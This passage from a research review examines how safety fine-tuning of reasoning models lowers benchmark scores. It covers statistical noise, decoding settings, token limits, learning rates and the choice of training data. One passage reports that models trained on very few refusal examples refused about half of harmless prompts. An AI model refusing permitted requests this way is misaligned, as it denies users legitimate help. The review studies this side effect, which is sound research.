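The four studies used different safety data, which probably explains part of the gap between a loss of 31 points and a loss of one. Differences in data can't explain the whole gap, because tests of the same data on the same model also disagree. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, as Huang and colleagues had done, but found a loss of 16.5 points on the three benchmarks where the earlier test had found 30.9. Papers also differ in how many questions they ask, how the model picks its words, how long it may write and how strongly the safety training changes its weights. Researchers have measured the effects of the first three directly, but most of the evidence on the strength of training is indirect.

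### Chance on small tests

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 40% on the 30 AIME problems has a standard error of 8.9 points, so another set of equally hard problems could easily give 31% or 49%. The scores before and after safety training each have such an error, and if the two are independent, the standard error of the drop is the square root of the sum of their squares. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in 20.

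Here is the same arithmetic for the s1.1-32B results of Huang and colleagues, in percentage points:

| Safety data | Test | Drop | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| DirectRefusal | GPQA Diamond | 23.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| DirectRefusal | MATH-500 | 42.8 | 2.6 | 16.7 |
| SafeChain subset | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
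| SafeChain subset | GPQA Diamond | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| SafeChain subset | MATH-500 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Chance can't explain the DirectRefusal losses. The fall on GPQA from 58.6% to 51.5% after training on the SafeChain subset is much weaker evidence of a real loss, and the drop on AIME is smaller than its standard error. The evidence is stronger when the three tests are combined. After training on the SafeChain subset, the model gave 38 fewer right answers out of 728, with a standard error of about 14. That is a drop of 2.7 standard errors, so the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. LIMO's eight-point drop on GPQA is only 1.6 standard errors, and no other tests support it.

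This arithmetic treats the two scores as if the model had faced different questions each time. In fact it faced the same ones, and a paired comparison uses that. Let $b$ be the number of questions the model got right only before safety training, and $c$ the number it got right only afterwards. The net loss is $b - c$ questions, with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

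On GPQA, s1.1-32B answered a net 14 fewer questions correctly after training on the SafeChain subset. That drop is 1.4 standard errors if the scores before and after training are treated as independent. A paired comparison, which tracks how the result on each question changed, could make the drop clearer. If 22 answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the standard error would be 5.4 questions and the drop would be 2.6 standard errors. If those counts were 56 and 42, pairing would make no difference. The published tables give only totals, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

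Pairing removes the luck of which questions are on the test, but not the luck of a single attempt, since a model that samples its words may solve a hard problem once and fail it the next time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that AIME 2024 scores could vary by as much as 15 points. In a later set of tests, the distilled 7B model averaged 52.3% on AIME over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and 94.1% on MATH-500 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

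Averaging $k$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so ten runs would reduce it from 6.3 points to 2.0. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME. Fewer runs can still mislead, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes differences even between two sets of five. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted every problem eight times under each of three seeds, and its average on AIME 2024 still ranged from 42.9% to 47.5% across seeds. Over four competitions with 120 problems in total, the range narrowed to 1.3 points.

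Researchers outside safety also often mistake this kind of variation for an effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from extra RL, and found no significant improvement over the distilled 1.5B model the developers had started from.

### Greedy and sampled answers

*SafeChain* used greedy decoding for every reasoning score, so the model always picked the most likely next token and gave one answer per question. Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers at a temperature of 0.6, which sometimes lets the model pick less likely tokens. This difference may be why training on the SafeChain dataset seemed to raise the 8B model's AIME score by 27 points in *SafeChain* but lower it by 10 in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

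The two papers report similar scores for the trained model, 43.3% and 40.5%, but their scores for the untrained model differ by 34 points. The apparent gain therefore comes almost entirely from a low starting score. The table compares AIME 2024 scores for distilled DeepSeek models before any safety training.

| Source | Decoding | 1.5B | 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeChain* | Greedy, one attempt | – | 40.0 | 16.7 |
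| Wang and colleagues | Greedy, one attempt | 30.0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Ten runs, sampling settings tuned for each model | 28.7 | 52.3 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several attempts, temperature 0.6 | 31.0 | 62.2 | 50.6 |

The 7B and 8B models did worse with greedy decoding, and the 1.5B model did about the same. A likely reason is that greedy decoding can trap a reasoning model in a loop, where it repeats the same passage until it runs out of space. To limit repetition, *SafeChain* penalised repeated tokens in the coding tests, but not in the maths tests. If the 8B model looped on several AIME problems before fine-tuning but not after, its score would rise without any gain in mathematical skill. Nobody has published a count of the loops, so this remains a guess. The penalty may also have lowered the coding scores, because programs have to repeat variable names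 and keywords. That could help explain the 7B model's oddly low starting score on HumanEval in *SafeChain*.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence, but the re-test by Zhang and colleagues doesn't firmly establish a loss from SafeChain either. Their AIME scores are consistent with three attempts per problem, with a few attempts missing from the count. The original model would then have got 44 of 87 right, and the SafeChain model 34 of 84. If the 8B model varies between runs as much as the 7B model does, the ten-point difference is about two standard errors. The SafeChain model also scored 1.2 points lower on both MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, but 1.7 points higher on GPQA. The average over all four tests fell by 2.7 points, nearly all of it because of AIME.

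Greedy decoding also hides the role of chance in a score without removing it. Fine-tuning shifts every probability slightly, and one changed token early in a solution can change the rest of it. Greedy scores from before and after training are therefore more like single attempts than exact measurements.

Temperature alone changed scores by up to 15 points in experiments by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and accuracy tended to peak at higher temperatures. Differences in hardware across five computing clusters changed the distilled 7B model's AIME score by up to 6 points and another model's by up to 8, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds. s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one common testing program and 17.7% with another, on the same hardware and with the same seeds and sampling settings. Effects of this size matter little when a team tests both versions of a model in the same way, but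 they make it unsafe to compare a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from another.

### Re-tests of the same data

The two DirectRefusal experiments on s1.1-32B are nearly identical as described. Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate, decay schedule and number of passes as the earlier recipe, again updated all the weights, and tested with the same program, LM Evaluation Harness. Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers. The scores are percentages.

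| Test | Huang and colleagues, before | After | Xie and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6 | 35.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 48.8 | 92.6 | 74.4 |

The loss on GPQA was nearly the same in both tests. On AIME, the model's score before safety training was 40.0% in one test and 26.7% in the other, a difference of four problems that could easily be due to chance. The model's developers had reported 56.7%.

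On MATH-500, the untrained scores agree to within a point, but the trained scores differ by 128 problems, almost nine standard errors. Some difference in training or grading must be responsible. Neither paper gives the batch size, the number of examples in each update, and a smaller batch would mean more updates. The order of the examples could also matter. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers, and it may have accepted oddly formatted ones that a stricter grader would reject. Neither team reports repeating the training with another random seed, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same training would differ. Even so, the model lost a great deal in both tests, and that shared finding deserves more weight than either exact figure.

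STAR-1 also showed larger losses when another team tested it. Sun and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, measured average losses of 2.5 points at 1.5B, 4.0 at 7B and 4.7 at 14B. Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, had reported 1.2, 3.0 and 1.4. The teams used different sets of tests, which explains some of the gap, and each had some reason to prefer its own result. But scores fell in 14 of Sun and colleagues' 15 comparisons, so a small real loss seems likely.

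Comparing scores from different papers can hide a loss, as the 14B model shows. In the re-test by Sun and colleagues, training on STAR-1 lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 94.0% to 88.6%. Wang and colleagues had measured 88.6% for the same model before any safety training. Comparing their "before" score with the "after" score from Sun and colleagues would show no loss.

### Token limits and missing answers

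A reasoning model that runs out of tokens in the middle of its trace gets no credit for that problem. This seldom happens with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests a method for more efficient reasoning, reports that 3% of ordinary runs reached that limit on AIME 2024 and 0.3% did on GPQA Diamond. Xie and colleagues allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and the answer together. The two models in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* wrote over 17,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem on average, so a 5,000-token limit would probably cut off most of their attempts. The 5,000-token limit may also explain the low AIME score of s1.1-32B before safety training.

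A limit this low could make the safety tax look too small or too large. It penalizes the model without safety training for long traces, so if safety training shortens those traces, the tax may look too small. If safety training lengthens them, the limit would exaggerate the tax.

Results from the smaller s1.1-7B seem at first to confirm that the limit lowered scores. It got 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model its developers built it from. Reasoning training doesn't usually lower scores that much. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the distilled 7B model scored 49.3% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 51.2% of the Qwen chat model of that size.

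But other scores suggest that truncation is not the explanation. s1.1-7B got 81.4% on MATH-500 under the 5,000-token limit, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 80.8% with 32,768 tokens. The limit therefore does not seem to have lowered the model's score on competition maths, and it is hard to see why it would halve the score on multiple-choice questions. The chat model scored only 19.2% on MATH-500 in the tests by Xie and colleagues, but 77.1% in those by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Chat models write fairly short solutions, so a token limit is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points. It is more likely that a problem with the prompt or the grading led the software to mark many right answers as wrong, from the chat model on MATH-500 and from the reasoning model on the multiple-choice questions.

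Some scores after safety training also suggest missing answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. After training on R1-ACT, another safety dataset, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on more than 12,000 questions. A model that merely reasoned badly would score higher. The final answer is empty in R1-ACT's harmful examples, and the model may have learned to leave it empty elsewhere.

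None of this eliminates the loss from DirectRefusal. Without MMLU-Pro, the average loss for s1.1-7B rises from 39 points to 47. A missing answer still fails the user, but it may be easier to fix than a loss of reasoning ability. Xie and colleagues don't report how many responses reached the limit or lacked a recognisable answer, so readers can't tell from the scores how much of the loss comes from missing answers and how much from weaker reasoning.

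### Learning rate and number of updates

The four original studies also trained with very different intensity. AdamW, the usual method for updating the weights, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most per update. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move.

| Study | Learning rate | Examples per update | Updates | Rough ceiling |
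|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, STAR-1 | 0.00001 | 128 | 40 | 0.0004 |
| Zhang and colleagues, RealSafe-R1 | 0.000005 | 128 | About 117 | 0.0006 |
| Huang and colleagues, both datasets | 0.00005 | Not given | 40 to 625 | 0.002 to 0.03 |
| *SafeChain*, both datasets | 0.00001 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

If Huang and colleagues used a batch size between 8 and 128, as the other studies did, their ceiling on how far the weights could move was 5 to 80 times as high as STAR-1's, which fits their larger loss. But the *SafeChain* models had the highest ceiling, about 250 times STAR-1's, and those trained on R1-70B's traces lost little. The control models, trained with the same prompts and settings, lost far more on LiveCodeBench. So training intensity alone doesn't determine the loss, and the data also matters. Weights rarely move as far as the ceiling allows because successive updates partly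 cancel out, and they may cancel more when the training text resembles what the model already writes.

None of the four studies varied the learning rate or the number of passes while keeping the data fixed, so the closest thing to a test of learning rate is a comparison between two papers. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at 0.00005, five times the original rate, and average accuracy fell 17 points, from 57.8% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues had found an average loss of 1.1 points. The higher rate is a plausible cause of the larger loss, but the model, the tests and the token limit also differed. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and what they learned may be easier to overwrite than the reasoning of models distilled on 800,000.

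The evidence on the amount of training is more direct. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal subsets of different sizes, starting with 100 examples, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. With a fixed number of passes through the data, more examples also mean more updates, so this result doesn't separate the effect of new text from that of extra updates. Quantity mattered far less with SafeChain data, where reasoning accuracy fell by about one more point when Wang and colleagues used 40,000 examples instead of 1,000. More training seems to do serious damage only with some kinds of data, at least at the learning rates these teams used.

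*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) varied the settings systematically, though for a different problem. It measured how much safety four chat models lost when fine-tuned on harmless tasks, using four LoRA configurations and checking the results after each of five passes through the training data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common again, so a team that stopped after two passes would reach a different conclusion from one that stopped after five. The equivalent experiment for the safety tax would be to train s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal at several learning rates and test it after every pass. This would take fairly little compute and would show how much of the 31-point loss came from the refusals and how much from the settings.

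### What a fair test would report

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings to meet a stated goal, not arbitrarily. For the safety tax, the natural goal is a level of safety. A team could train with each dataset until the model answers, say, 5% of harmful prompts, and then compare reasoning scores. Otherwise the comparison favours whichever dataset changes the model least. The safety score also needs checking, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labelled many incoherent one-character replies unsafe and often disagreed with a second judge, which measured whether the model complied.

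For the reasoning scores, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a token limit high enough for complete traces, the model's proper chat format, a grader that recognises equivalent answers, and public code and outputs. A before-and-after test should also report per-question results, so that others can make the paired comparison, and the share of responses that never reached an answer. It should state the batch size and number of updates. It should also include repeated training runs, because asking one trained model the same questions many times doesn't show how the next training run would turn out.

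The choice of test matters as much as the number of runs. AIME scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run, so reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 80 runs before safety training and 80 after. On MATH-500, the same model's scores varied by only 0.3 points, so one run before and one after would be enough. However, a model that already scores 94% on MATH-500 could get worse at the hardest problems with little effect on its total.

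## Experiments that change the safety data

The safety datasets in the first studies differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the loss in reasoning ability. Other teams have since kept the model and training settings fixed and changed only the examples. They varied the form of the reasoning trace, its author, the number of examples and the share of harmless ones. Several of these teams suspect a single cause, a distribution shift between the safety text and the model's own writing.

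### Length and structure of the trace

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared six kinds of response to harmful prompts as training data. They reused the instructions that a separate group, the RealSafe-R1 team, had given DeepSeek-R1. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected responses of each kind, and kept those that passed a safety classifier. Each training set had 1,000 of these responses, plus 100 harmless prompts with R1's answers.

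The table gives each model's average percentage score on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, averaged over the four models and three ways of asking. The 7B, 8B and 32B models are distilled DeepSeek models.

| Safety responses | Writer | 7B | 8B | Qwen3-14B | 32B | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 | 58.8 |
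| Ordinary traces | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.8 | 45.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 40.8 |
| Traces that look for risks (RealSafe-R1 instructions) | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.6 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 11.5 |
| Traces that refuse without hesitation | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.9 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| Short traces | GPT-4o | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 6.8 |
| Checklist of eight kinds of harm | GPT-4o | 57.4 | 45.3 | 79.0 | 74.8 | 4.2 |
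| Empty trace and a fixed refusal | – | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 31.5 |

With any kind of non-empty trace, the mean change across the four models ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of less than half a point. With empty traces, the mean loss was 8.8 points, nearly all of it in the two largest models.

Those two models scored worse on different tests. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench but kept its AIME score. The 32B model kept its coding score but fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, slightly below its 52.5% on the much harder AIME. A model that had only become worse at maths would still do better on the easier test. The 32B model may instead have learned to leave its reasoning trace empty on problems that look easy, or to give its answer in a form the grader missed.

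Xie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that shorter traces give a better balance of safety and reasoning, but it supports that claim only weakly. Models trained on the short traces scored higher than those trained on the unhesitating ones at all four sizes, with similar safety, but only by 0.4 to 1.9 points. That difference may not be due to length, because R1 wrote the unhesitating traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues claim only that short traces work about as well as long ones.

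The content of the trace mattered much more for safety. R1's ordinary traces often reject the harmful request but hesitate over its framing, for example whether to adopt the persona that a jailbreak asks for. This hesitation appeared in a third of the traces before filtering and in two-thirds afterwards, because the safety classifier did not flag it. In a test with 250 examples per set, removing every other risky pattern did not help, but removing the hesitation as well cut unsafe answers from 45% to 21%. The same hesitation may be one reason SafeChain, which also filters a DeepSeek model's ordinary traces, improves safety so little.

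Unlike the first four studies, this one also tested the effect of the learning rate, varying it from 0.000001 to 0.0001 on the 7B model while keeping the data fixed. Reasoning declined markedly at the higher rates, and safety got worse too. The best rate was 0.000005, apparently the one used for the results in the table. The small losses there may therefore depend as much on the low learning rate as on good traces.

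#### A fixed harm check

To make reasoning models act on the harm they can already recognise, In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, gave every trace the same three steps:

1. The trace restates the request.
2. It judges the request in one sentence that begins "I think this instruction is".
3. If the request is harmful, a stock sentence ends the trace. If not, the trace goes on to plan an answer.

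The harmful examples have no final answer. The average example is 171 tokens long, compared with 359 in STAR-1 and 1,052 in SafeChain. The team trained four distilled DeepSeek models, from 1.5B to 14B parameters, on 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights. Training reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests from 75–79% to 10–17%. Average reasoning scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.7 points.

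The team also trained two models on refusals without the harm check, to measure its effect. The 7B model's reasoning average fell from 72.6% to 55.8% without the check, but only to 69.8% with it. The 8B model's average fell from 58.1% to 54.1% without the check and rose to 58.7% with it. Both versions reduced compliance with harmful requests to below 8%. The harm check, a trace of a few sentences, therefore prevented most of the loss, at least on these tests, which cut AIME answers off at 8,000 tokens.

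The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of training on bare refusals. The distilled 7B model's reasoning score fell 17 points in *R1-ACT* but did not change in the study by Zhang, Loye and colleagues. However, the model in the second study answered 63.3% of the harmful prompts unsafely both before and after training, so its unchanged reasoning score is weak evidence that a model can learn to refuse this way without reasoning worse. The second study's training set also included 100 harmless prompts with full traces, while the one in *R1-ACT* had none.

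The harm check also does not preserve a model's accuracy under every kind of training. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the R1-ACT data, but updated all the weights at five times the original learning rate. Average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 21.1%.

### Examples in the model's own words

Nearly all these examples came from a model other than the one in training. Xie and colleagues suspected that this was the source of the loss, and designed distribution-grounded refinement (DGR) to remove it:

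1. The target model reads an existing safety trace and expresses it in its own words.
2. It does the same, separately, for the answer.
3. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or contains words such as "rephrase", which suggest that the model is commenting on the task. The original text takes the place of each rejected piece.
4. Supervised fine-tuning goes ahead as before, with the same settings.

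The table shows average accuracy in percent for s1.1-7B. The last two columns leave out MMLU-Pro, where this study's scores look unreliable even before safety training.

| Safety data | Original text | Rewritten text | Original, without MMLU-Pro | Rewritten, without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8 | – | 67.4 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 58.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 26.6 | 50.1 |
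| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 50.6 | 56.3 |

Rewriting the refusals recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, and the average safety rate stayed above 96%. On s1.1-32B, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original refusals and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones. Slightly changing the rewriting instructions shifted the 7B result by only 2.2 points.

Rewriting STAR-1 raised the model's score by only 3.4 points, partly because the original dataset had done less damage and partly because the unreliable MMLU-Pro score fell further. On the other three tests, the gain was 5.7 points, but all three rewritten datasets still left the model 9 to 17 points below its starting score. Rewriting therefore doesn't remove the tax under these settings.

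The published examples show that rewriting changed the content of the data as well as who wrote it. In one example, DirectRefusal's stock reasoning trace became "For safety, I must not answer this question." The new trace is still one line, but the training set no longer repeats the same sentence 1,000 times. The answer also changed, and now suggests legal products to sell online, such as e-books and courses.

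In a STAR-1 example, the original trace opens with "Okay, so the user is asking", much as a reasoning model thinks. The rewrite is a formal summary with headings for the safety decision and the response plan, and it arguably reads less like a reasoning trace than the original. The method gives the model only the old trace or answer to rephrase, without the user's request as a separate input. The rewrite therefore reflects how the model paraphrases, which may differ from how it would think about the request.

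#### ThinkSafe

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had the model write its safety data from scratch. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt in SafeChain, saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. They gave it the harmless prompts unchanged. Llama Guard removed unsafe responses, and they trained the model on the rest with the added instruction removed. The instruction relies on the model's existing ability to recognise harm, so the method wouldn't work on a model that had never learned to refuse.

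They compared it with other datasets on seven Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models, from 0.6B to 8B, using LoRA for every method. Averaged over the seven, reasoning accuracy changed as follows:

| Safety data | Mean change in reasoning | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | +1.1 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| STAR-1 | −0.9 | −3.3 to +2.5 |
| DirectRefusal | −1.5 | −4.7 to +1.9 |
| SafeChain | −1.5 | −5.1 to +2.6 |

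The self-written data did best, by two to three points. The largest gain, on the distilled 1.5B model, came mostly from AIME, where the score rose from 21.3% to 32.9%. Safety improved unevenly. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, but the distilled 1.5B model still answered 74.1% of StrongREJECT prompts harmfully.

The instruction to refuse was essential. Lee and colleagues also applied SafeChain's filter to responses the model generated without that instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five attempts were safe. Training on this data left Qwen3-8B slightly less safe than before. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the filter keeps that prompt with probability $\alpha^5$. This is 33% at $\alpha = 0.8$ but 0.03% at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the prompts that the model usually answers unsafely almost never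 reach the training set.

#### Swapping data between models

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether it matters which model writes the safety data. They had Qwen3-1.7B and the distilled 1.5B DeepSeek model each write safety data by the ThinkSafe method, then trained each model on the other's data. The prompts, the instruction and the approximate model size stayed the same. Both models got worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with only half a point when it was trained on its own data.

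Imitating a weaker model can't easily explain a drop that large, because Qwen3-1.7B ended up at about 42% on these tests, while the DeepSeek model it was copying scored 53.8%. Training Qwen3-1.7B on other text it hadn't written did far less harm. SafeChain lowered its score by 3.9 points, and STAR-1 didn't lower it at all. Something about the DeepSeek model's data was unusually damaging, but the swap does not show what.

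Training on another model's responses can also do harm when those responses contain no reasoning traces. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat and reasoning models on about 28,000 responses by OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in ten languages. Accuracy on GSM8K fell in all three, from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen3-8B, and the models became easier to jailbreak. The loss of accuracy persisted when the team removed the responses closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The team used LoRA, but at a learning rate of 0.0002, 20 times the rate in ThinkSafe, and did not test responses written by the models themselves for comparison.

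Training a model on text it wrote itself can still hurt its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept those in its harmless examples, the distilled 8B model's average reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. They suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt a model's habit of reasoning, though they did not test this directly.

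### Number of examples

When Xie and colleagues raised the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's score fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. These scores are probably for MATH-500, because the decline is consistent with the 10.2% the model scored on that test after training on all 1,000 examples. If so, the first 100 examples had already lowered the score by about 25 points, from 81.4% before training on any of these examples.

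In a second series, they kept the total at 600 and raised the rewritten share from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. But with 600 original examples, accuracy was 16.4% in the first series and 29.0% in the second, a gap of nearly 13 points between runs that should match. Different samples of examples could explain the gap, or training may vary a lot between runs. The 37-point rise is too large to dismiss, but differences of ten points between single runs in this study deserve little weight.

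Using more safety data had no such effect in the gentler experiments. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the distilled 7B model on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples with reasoning traces, and its reasoning stayed steady at every amount. Training on 1,000 examples was enough for most of the improvement in safety.

Choosing examples well can reduce the number further. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a small classifier, or probe, to read from a model's internal activations how likely it is to refuse. On harmful prompts, several poorly aligned models showed a strong intention to refuse through most of the trace, and then a sudden drop over the last few tokens before the answer. The team scored each example by the size of that drop,

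$$\text{MS} = I - I',$$

where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the trace and $I'$ the score at the end. A prompt on which the score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 would get 0.7, and one on which it stayed at 0.9 would get zero. They then trained on the 700 highest-scoring examples out of about 40,000.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, in percent, for two distilled DeepSeek models.

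| Examples | Chosen by | MMLU-Pro, 7B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4 | 42.7 | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| 40,000 | No selection | 42.9 | 40.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 21,566 | Keyword rules | 43.4 | 40.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 5,616 | Judge model | 43.7 | 40.8 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 700 | Refusal drop | 44.7 | 41.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions, so the losses of 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on the full dataset are probably real. Training on the 700 examples reduced the losses to 1.0 and 0.7 points but led to somewhat more harmful answers. The 700 examples were not compared with 700 random ones, so the smaller losses could come from using fewer examples alone. MMLU-Pro is also a weak test of long reasoning. The only other reasoning test used school science questions, and the models scored about 41% on it, which is low enough that they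 may have answered without a full trace.

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from DirectRefusal, STAR-1 or R1-ACT, and its average safety rate rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%. The trained models also refused about half or more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Five passes over ten examples amount to at most 50 updates, which may be few enough to avoid harming reasoning, but the paper gives no reasoning scores for these runs.

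### Harmless and maths examples

Developers often add ordinary requests to safety data so that the model continues to train on useful answers. In two studies, adding a small number of these requests had little effect on reasoning. Adding 100 harmless examples to R1-ACT changed the average reasoning score from 69.8% to 69.5% for the 7B model and from 58.7% to 59.8% for the 8B model. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that reasoning stayed close to its original level with or without their 100 harmless prompts. The main benefit in both studies was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

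Adding more harmless prompts to the safety data doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning is protected. More than half of SafeChain consists of answers to harmless prompts, but in tests by Lee and colleagues, training on it lowered the reasoning scores of Qwen3-0.6B by 5.1 points and Qwen3-1.7B by 3.9. ThinkSafe, which uses the same prompts with the model's own answers, lowered them by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Training on another model's long answers may teach a small model to reason in an unfamiliar way, even when the prompts are harmless.

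Lee and colleagues also found a better way to train on the harmless examples. Usually, the model learns to reproduce one sampled response. In a variant of ThinkSafe, it instead learned to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token throughout that response, which keeps it much closer to its old behaviour. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the reasoning average from 44.0% to 45.5%, just above the original model's 45.0%, and slightly improved safety.

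Adding maths problems with full reasoning traces to the safety data would be the most direct way to protect a model's maths ability. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains a model over several rounds to reason about safety rules, adds general data with reasoning to each later round to preserve general ability. But none of the supervised comparisons above added maths problems to a fixed set of safety examples, so it is unclear how many maths problems would offset the effect of 1,000 direct refusals.

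### Distribution shift as the cause

Because SFT pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds unlikely, unfamiliar text should change the weights more than familiar text with the same meaning. Lee and colleagues make part of this argument exact. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses before safety training, $\alpha$ the probability that a response is safe, and $p^+$ the same distribution restricted to safe responses. For any distribution $r$ of safe training text,

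$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the minimum divergence needed to make the model safe. If the model already answers a prompt safely a quarter of the time, this term is 1.39. The second term is the extra divergence that comes from using someone else's wording, and it is zero only if the training text has the same distribution as the model's own safe responses. ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach zero on harmful prompts, because the instruction to refuse changes the wording. The identity also describes only the divergence between distributions of text, and as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a smaller divergence need not mean a smaller loss of reasoning.

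Xie and colleagues support the explanation with a correlation. After each training run, they compared the model's MATH-500 solutions with those of the original model, using measures of shared wording and shared meaning. Similarity and accuracy both fell as they added original refusals. Accuracy rose as they increased the rewritten share, and so did similarity on most of the measures. But similarity shows how far the model's output moved during training, not how unfamiliar the training text was. A model that has stopped working through maths problems will write solutions unlike its old ones whatever the cause, so the correlation would appear under almost any explanation of the loss.

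Perplexity is a better measure because it can be calculated on the training text before training starts. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.55 on the model's own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1. The model scored 64.9% before training, 64.4% after training on its own data and 65.0% after training on STAR-1, so the much less familiar text did no measurable damage in this case.

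Zhang, Loye and colleagues offer similar evidence. They trained the distilled 7B model on long traces from R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on short ones from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reasoning averages after training were all between 58.3% and 60.3%, compared with 58.4% before. R1's traces gave no advantage, although they should have been the most familiar, since the 7B model had learned to reason from R1's text.

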